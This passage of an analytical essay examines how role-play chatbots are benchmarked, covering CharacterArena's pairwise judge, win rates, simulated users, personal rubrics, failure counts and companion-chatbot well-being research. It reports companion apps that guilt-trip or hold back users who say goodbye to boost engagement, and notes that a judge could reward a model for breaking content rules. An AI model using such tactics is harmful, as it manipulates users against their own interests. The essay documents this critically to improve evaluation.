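Some of these disagreements are probably noise on both sides. Twelve of the 20 models have average ratings between 4.29 and 4.42 out of 5, so a tiny change in a model's average can move it several places. The human ranking of whole conversations is based on only 26 to 65 votes per model, and its intervals are even wider than those for single replies.

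The judge's instructions also matter. *RP-Bench* has a second, stricter scoring method that starts at 100 and deducts points for flaws such as overwritten prose and recycled descriptions. Its scores don't track the votes on whole conversations, with a correlation of about −0.26 for each model's average score and 0.07 for its median. Each model has only 6 to 20 of these scores, so this result is uncertain too, but it is plausible that people forgive many small flaws in a story they enjoy. CharacterArena's prompt falls between the two methods because it combines an overall question about the user's experience with a long list of faults to look for.

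The 0.495 comes from ratings of one session at a time, so it doesn't directly measure how well pairwise verdicts rank models. Direct comparison might separate the models that get nearly identical ratings. It might also add errors, because most of the benchmark's pairwise verdicts changed when the order was swapped.

A direct test of CharacterArena could start with its four commercial models. They form six pairs, so 50 scenes per pair would give 300 pairs of conversations. If three people read each pair and answered the judge's question, with the same options for a tie, their 900 verdicts would be enough to compare with the judge's on the same conversations, looking at single pairs, margins and the models' ranking. Publishing each human verdict beside the judge's would also show which models benefit when the two disagree.

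## What a win does not show

Even if CharacterArena's judge always chose the conversation that human readers would choose, a win would show only that those readers liked one conversation better than the other. They might have disliked both. The win also wouldn't show why they preferred it, whether users with other tastes would agree, or whether the conversation did anyone any good.

### The better of two bad conversations

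A win does not show that a model played its character well. Two models might both play Sun Wukong badly, one by repeating the same boast for 15 turns and the other by no longer portraying him as a monkey. If the judge picks the first, that model gets the same credit as it would for a brilliant performance against a good rival.

A win rate also counts how often a model wins, not by how much. *AdaMARP* has separate scores for the Qwen models in its CharacterArena matrix, on a scale from 0 to 10 where 5 means acceptable. The paper's new model scored 8.72:

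| Opponent | New model's win rate | Opponent's score | New model's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 94% | 8.37 | 0.35 |
| CoSER | 99% | 8.15 | 0.57 |
| Crab | 84% | 6.88 | 1.84 |
| BeyondDialogue | 100% | 6.61 | 2.11 |

The new model beats the original Qwen model in 94% of scenes, although its score is only 0.35 points higher and both are far above the pass mark. Crab trails the new model by much more but loses to it less often. The scores use different criteria from the verdicts, so they explain the win rates only loosely. They do show that the original model was already good by this judge's standard, which the matrix does not.

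An evaluator can relate win rates to absolute quality by adding a reference whose quality readers know. For example, a professional writer could play Sun Wukong in the same 50 scenes, opposite the same simulator. A model that won 45% of its comparisons with the writer would be good in absolute terms, whatever its results against other models. Since the choice of baseline can change a ranking, these comparisons should supplement the full matrix, not replace it.

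A pass mark takes less work, but whether a model passes depends heavily on the scale. *RP-Bench* gives Claude Opus 4.7 an average of 4.54 out of 5 for complete sessions, the highest of its 20 models. Its stricter method, which deducts points for flaws, gives the same model 42.8 out of 100. In *AdaMARP*, the judge must start at 5 and go higher only with explicit evidence from the text, yet even the weakest model in the main results averages 5.61, so a pass mark of 5 would reject none of them.

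Rating scales also become less informative as models improve. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes a role-play rubric on which scores reached the top of the scale. Redesigning it widened the spread between models by 15% of the scale's range, but scores from a new rubric can't be compared with old ones. A pass mark based on human readers would be easier to interpret. Evaluators could ask readers whether they would have kept talking, then set the pass mark at the score above which most said yes.

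### One verdict for several abilities

Because CharacterArena's judge gives only an overall verdict, a model can win by a wide margin and still be worse at something that matters.

*AdaMARP* has a striking example. Its new model built on Llama-3.1-8B won 98% of its CharacterArena comparisons with Crab and 99% of those with CoSER. On CharacterBench, which scores 13 qualities from 1 to 5, it had the lowest average of the three:

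| CharacterBench | New model | Crab | CoSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 13 criteria | 3.52 | 3.60 | 3.53 |
| Engagement | 3.05 | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| Memory | 3.86 | 3.83 | 3.75 |
| Human-likeness | 2.89 | 3.02 | 2.70 |
| Staying moral with a hostile user | 4.59 | 4.78 | 4.92 |
| Staying moral as a character with toxic traits | 4.69 | 4.78 | 4.97 |

Different criteria explain part of the reversal. CharacterArena's checklist has no heading for morality, and without the two morality criteria the new model would average 3.31 and CoSER 3.27. The new model also scores highest for engagement, the quality closest to what CharacterArena's judge evaluates. But Crab would still lead with 3.38 if the morality criteria were removed, and it beats the new model on 10 of the 13 criteria.

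The unit of assessment also differs, because CharacterBench scores only single replies to existing conversations. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much an inherited conversation can affect scores. They rewrote the character's side of five real role-play conversations in two ways, once in vivid, specific language and once in dull, repetitive language, keeping the events the same. Four models then continued each version. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.1 scored 0.37 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro after the vivid version and 0.84 points higher after the dull one. A model may lose points for badly continuing dull writing that it would never have produced itself.

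CharacterBench also uses a different judge, its own scoring model. The new model's richer format and familiar scenarios may have helped it only in CharacterArena.

*AdaMARP* attributes the CharacterBench result mainly to training data, because Crab and CoSER were trained on many general instructions as well as role-play. Adding 22,425 general examples raised the new model's average to 3.57, enough to pass CoSER but not Crab, and lowered engagement from 3.05 to 2.84. The version with the higher CharacterBench average might therefore do worse in CharacterArena.

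The overall verdict is a good way to choose between two finished models for a general audience, because users decide whether to go on with a story rather than scoring it on 13 criteria, and an overall judgment weighs its faults and strengths as they would. But a developer who expects hostile users might still prefer CoSER, despite its 1% win rate, and one who wants to improve the losing model needs to know what went wrong.

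### Active users and longer stories

A test with a passive user who stays for 15 turns covers only some of what a role-play partner has to do. A model that is good at pushing its own plot might do badly with an active user who ignores Sun Wukong's mystery and proposes a business selling stolen peaches. In the conversation that Ye and colleagues print, Sun Wukong offers the user a token to call on him with. A 15-turn test can't show whether the model would remember that promise if the user came back a week later to use the token.

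The judge has to predict which character would keep a user talking, but the simulated user in the test can't leave.

Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark called PALATE with more realistic simulated users. Five volunteers each sent about 1,000 messages to role-play characters and rated the replies. For each volunteer, the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on that person's messages to write as the person did and end the conversation when the person might. They then showed a judge a real message and a simulated one and asked which came from the human. The judge picked the simulated message 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

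A general model given only a prompt fooled the judge 18% of the time, and adding a profile of the volunteer raised this to 24%. CharacterArena's simulator also relies on a prompt. Zhu and colleagues found that simulated users that relied on a prompt often wrote like narrators, which can steer the story. The simulator in the Sun Wukong conversation did something similar when it made the user a guard of the orchard.

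All five of PALATE's volunteers talked to characters played by the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so its simulators may not react realistically to models with very different styles. Its conversations also stop at a preset length, much shorter than a story that lasts for weeks.

The best argument for a simple simulator is that the test needs a controlled partner, not a perfect imitation of every user. If better models do better with any reasonable partner, the choice of partner hardly affects the ranking. *PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian et al., 2026) provides some support for this. It places the tested model in a social scene with characters played by Qwen3-32B. When the stronger GPT-4.1 replaced Qwen, scores rose slightly but the models' relative rankings remained stable. However, both partners were capable models following set roles, so this is weak evidence that rankings would stay stable if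 a user who wants to run the story replaced a passive one. Repeating some CharacterArena comparisons with an active simulator would test this directly.

### Different tastes behind one average

Suppose 60 of 100 users always prefer the Sun Wukong who builds a mystery and the other 40 always prefer the one who picks a fight. The mystery version wins 60% of comparisons. It would also win 60% if every user preferred it in 60% of scenes. In the first case, a service could please everyone by offering both versions, but the win rate doesn't show which case holds.

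PALATE tries to measure such differences. A language model reads a sample of each volunteer's conversations and ratings, then writes a rubric describing what that person enjoys. Volunteer 1's rubric favours concrete progress and characters who take the initiative. Volunteer 2's favours warmth that develops slowly and leaving the user in control, so an unprovoked attack by Sun Wukong would probably score poorly on it.

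GPT-5.5 then used the rubrics to score 16 models in conversations with the five simulated users. To check the rubrics, Zhu and colleagues took pairs of replies from real conversations that the rubric writer hadn't seen. They counted how often the scores put two replies in the same order as the volunteer's own ratings, with 50% expected by chance:

| Volunteer | Highest-scoring model | Rank of Qwen3-Max | Correct order, personal rubric | Correct order, general rubric |
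|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-Max | 1 | 54% | 46% |
| 2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 (tied) | 54% | 56% |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 | 71% | 48% |
| 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 74% | 62% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 53% | 43% |

No model ranks first for every volunteer. The most extreme case is Qwen3-Max, which ranks first for volunteer 1 and thirteenth for volunteer 4. On average, the personal rubrics put 61% of pairs in the right order and the general rubric 51%, so the general rubric was barely better than chance at predicting which replies a particular person had liked.

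But the personal rubrics work well for only two of the five volunteers. Volunteer 1's rubric is barely better than chance, which makes Qwen3-Max's first place there doubtful, especially since it leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by only 0.02 points. Qwen3-Max's low rank for volunteer 4 is more believable because that rubric is the most accurate. The volunteers also never ranked the 16 models themselves, so nobody knows whether they would agree with the winners PALATE assigns them.

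Tastes also overlap, since the same three models, MiniMax M2-her, Grok 4.3 and CoSER, are the bottom three for all five volunteers. An average preference can therefore identify models that few people would enjoy, and a developer who can release only one model has good reason to use the average. It is much less informative about which of several good models a particular user would like best.

### Appeal and the user's interests

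A judge that looks for the character who keeps people talking measures appeal. Suppose the user tells Sun Wukong that it is late and they need to sleep, and he grabs their sleeve and says that only a coward leaves before dawn. A judge might reward this reply because it is dramatic and in character and encourages the user to keep talking, even though it disregards their need to sleep.

Some commercial chatbots use similar tactics in earnest. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt or descriptions of physically holding the user back. These messages significantly increased engagement, so a test that rewarded engagement alone would count them as an improvement.

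According to the review *Human 2.0?*, users of companion chatbots spend nearly four times as long with them as people spend with other chatbots, such as ChatGPT, but findings on well-being are mixed. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites evidence on both sides. Many studies have found that people with a strong parasocial attachment, a one-sided emotional bond, tend to have lower well-being. Others have found that talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

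A correlation can't show that the chatbot causes the harm, because lonely people may be more likely to seek one out. Following the same people over time helps a little. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, through less interaction with other people. The researchers corrected statistically for the 63% who dropped out, and the results were similar when they excluded people who had stopped using chatbots. But someone whose friendships were already fading might turn to a chatbot and also become unhappier, without the chatbot causing either change.

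A randomised trial deals with this problem by assigning people to use the chatbot at random. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. This is better evidence about cause than the Character.AI survey, but it covers only three weeks and people who were assigned a companion rather than choosing one. A trial of this size, with two equal groups and a simple comparison, would also often miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

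An average effect near zero can hide benefits for some people and harm for others, or both in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research that found a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but more problematic use. There are still few trials, and *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* notes that companion chatbot research relies more on observation than AI therapy research does. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* concludes that studies have documented dependence and loss of human contact in some groups, but haven't yet measured how much chatbots cause either one across the population.

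This evidence doesn't justify treating a high win rate as a warning sign. Ye and colleagues designed their criteria for entertainment, which is a legitimate aim. Novelists also want to keep people reading, and few people would judge a comedy by its health benefits. In the 21-day trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

The entertainment defence is stronger for someone who enjoys a story and can put it down than for someone who stays because a character made them feel guilty, and who may not be enjoying it. An evaluator could tell the two apart by asking users the next day whether they were glad they had spent the time.

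Safety needs a separate check even when the only aim is entertainment. CharacterArena instructs the competing models not to produce dangerous, violent, pornographic or political content, but this rule isn't on the judge's checklist. A model that broke it to write a more exciting fight could win the comparison.

### What to report beside a win rate

The cheapest addition is a separate verdict for each criterion. The judge already reads both conversations, so it could choose a winner on plot, coherence and fidelity as well as overall. PALATE's scores for whole conversations show how much this can reveal:

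| Score out of 5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the character stable | 4.41 | 4.38 |
| Moving the plot forward | 3.81 | 1.71 |
| Overall | 4.02 | 2.67 |

An overall verdict would correctly favour DeepSeek, but it wouldn't show Grok's developers that the model kept its characters stable and didn't move its plots forward. Such scores still depend on the judge. When two other models rescored a sample of the conversations, their overall rankings of the 16 models correlated with GPT-5.5's at 0.70 and 0.53.

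Counts of specific failures are easier to interpret, because an evaluator can define a failure and point to it in the transcript. RP-Bench found that Claude Opus 4.6 took control of the user's character in two of 44 tests (4.5%). It found no errors of tense or point of view in 33 tests, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, so measuring rare failures requires many more tests.

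Failure counts also show when a session goes very badly, whereas a win rate records it like any other loss. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks third in RP-Bench's human votes on whole conversations. Under the strict scoring method, its eight sessions have a median of 46.5 but an average of 19.4, because one session scored −177. A developer would want to read that session before releasing the model.

But a low failure rate doesn't guarantee an enjoyable story. GLM 5.1 had the fewest fatal flaws in RP-Bench, at one per nine sessions, but people who read whole conversations ranked it 19th out of 20. A table with both win rates and failure counts would let readers decide how much reliability to give up for a better story.

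In PersonaArena, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.2 each score a conversation on eight separate qualities, including knowledge, emotional expression, immersion and adaptability. The benchmark normally averages their scores. If the judges disagree strongly about one quality, each gives its reasons and quotes evidence, and GPT-4o-mini then sets the score.

The panel's overall scores correlated at 0.683 with human ratings, compared with 0.669 for Qwen3-32B alone, 0.484 for Mistral and 0.330 for DeepSeek-R1. In Shi and colleagues' results, Qwen3-32B alone agrees with people better than the panel does on four of the eight qualities, including immersion and coherence, although they say the panel does better on all eight. The panel offers little improvement over its best member and needs more than three times as many calls. Its main advantage is that the evaluator doesn't have to know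 in advance which judge is best. DeepSeek-R1's low correlation is a reason to try other judges in CharacterArena too, although DeepSeek-R1 might be better at comparing conversations than at scoring them.

The transcripts that CharacterArena already produces are enough for separate verdicts, failure counts and extra judges. Testing whether a model encourages dependence requires different conversations, because CharacterArena's user only wants Sun Wukong to stop eating the peaches. In *CoMPASS*, the simulated user withdraws from other people and comes to treat the chatbot as one of the most important relationships in their life, and the benchmark measures whether the model reinforces this.
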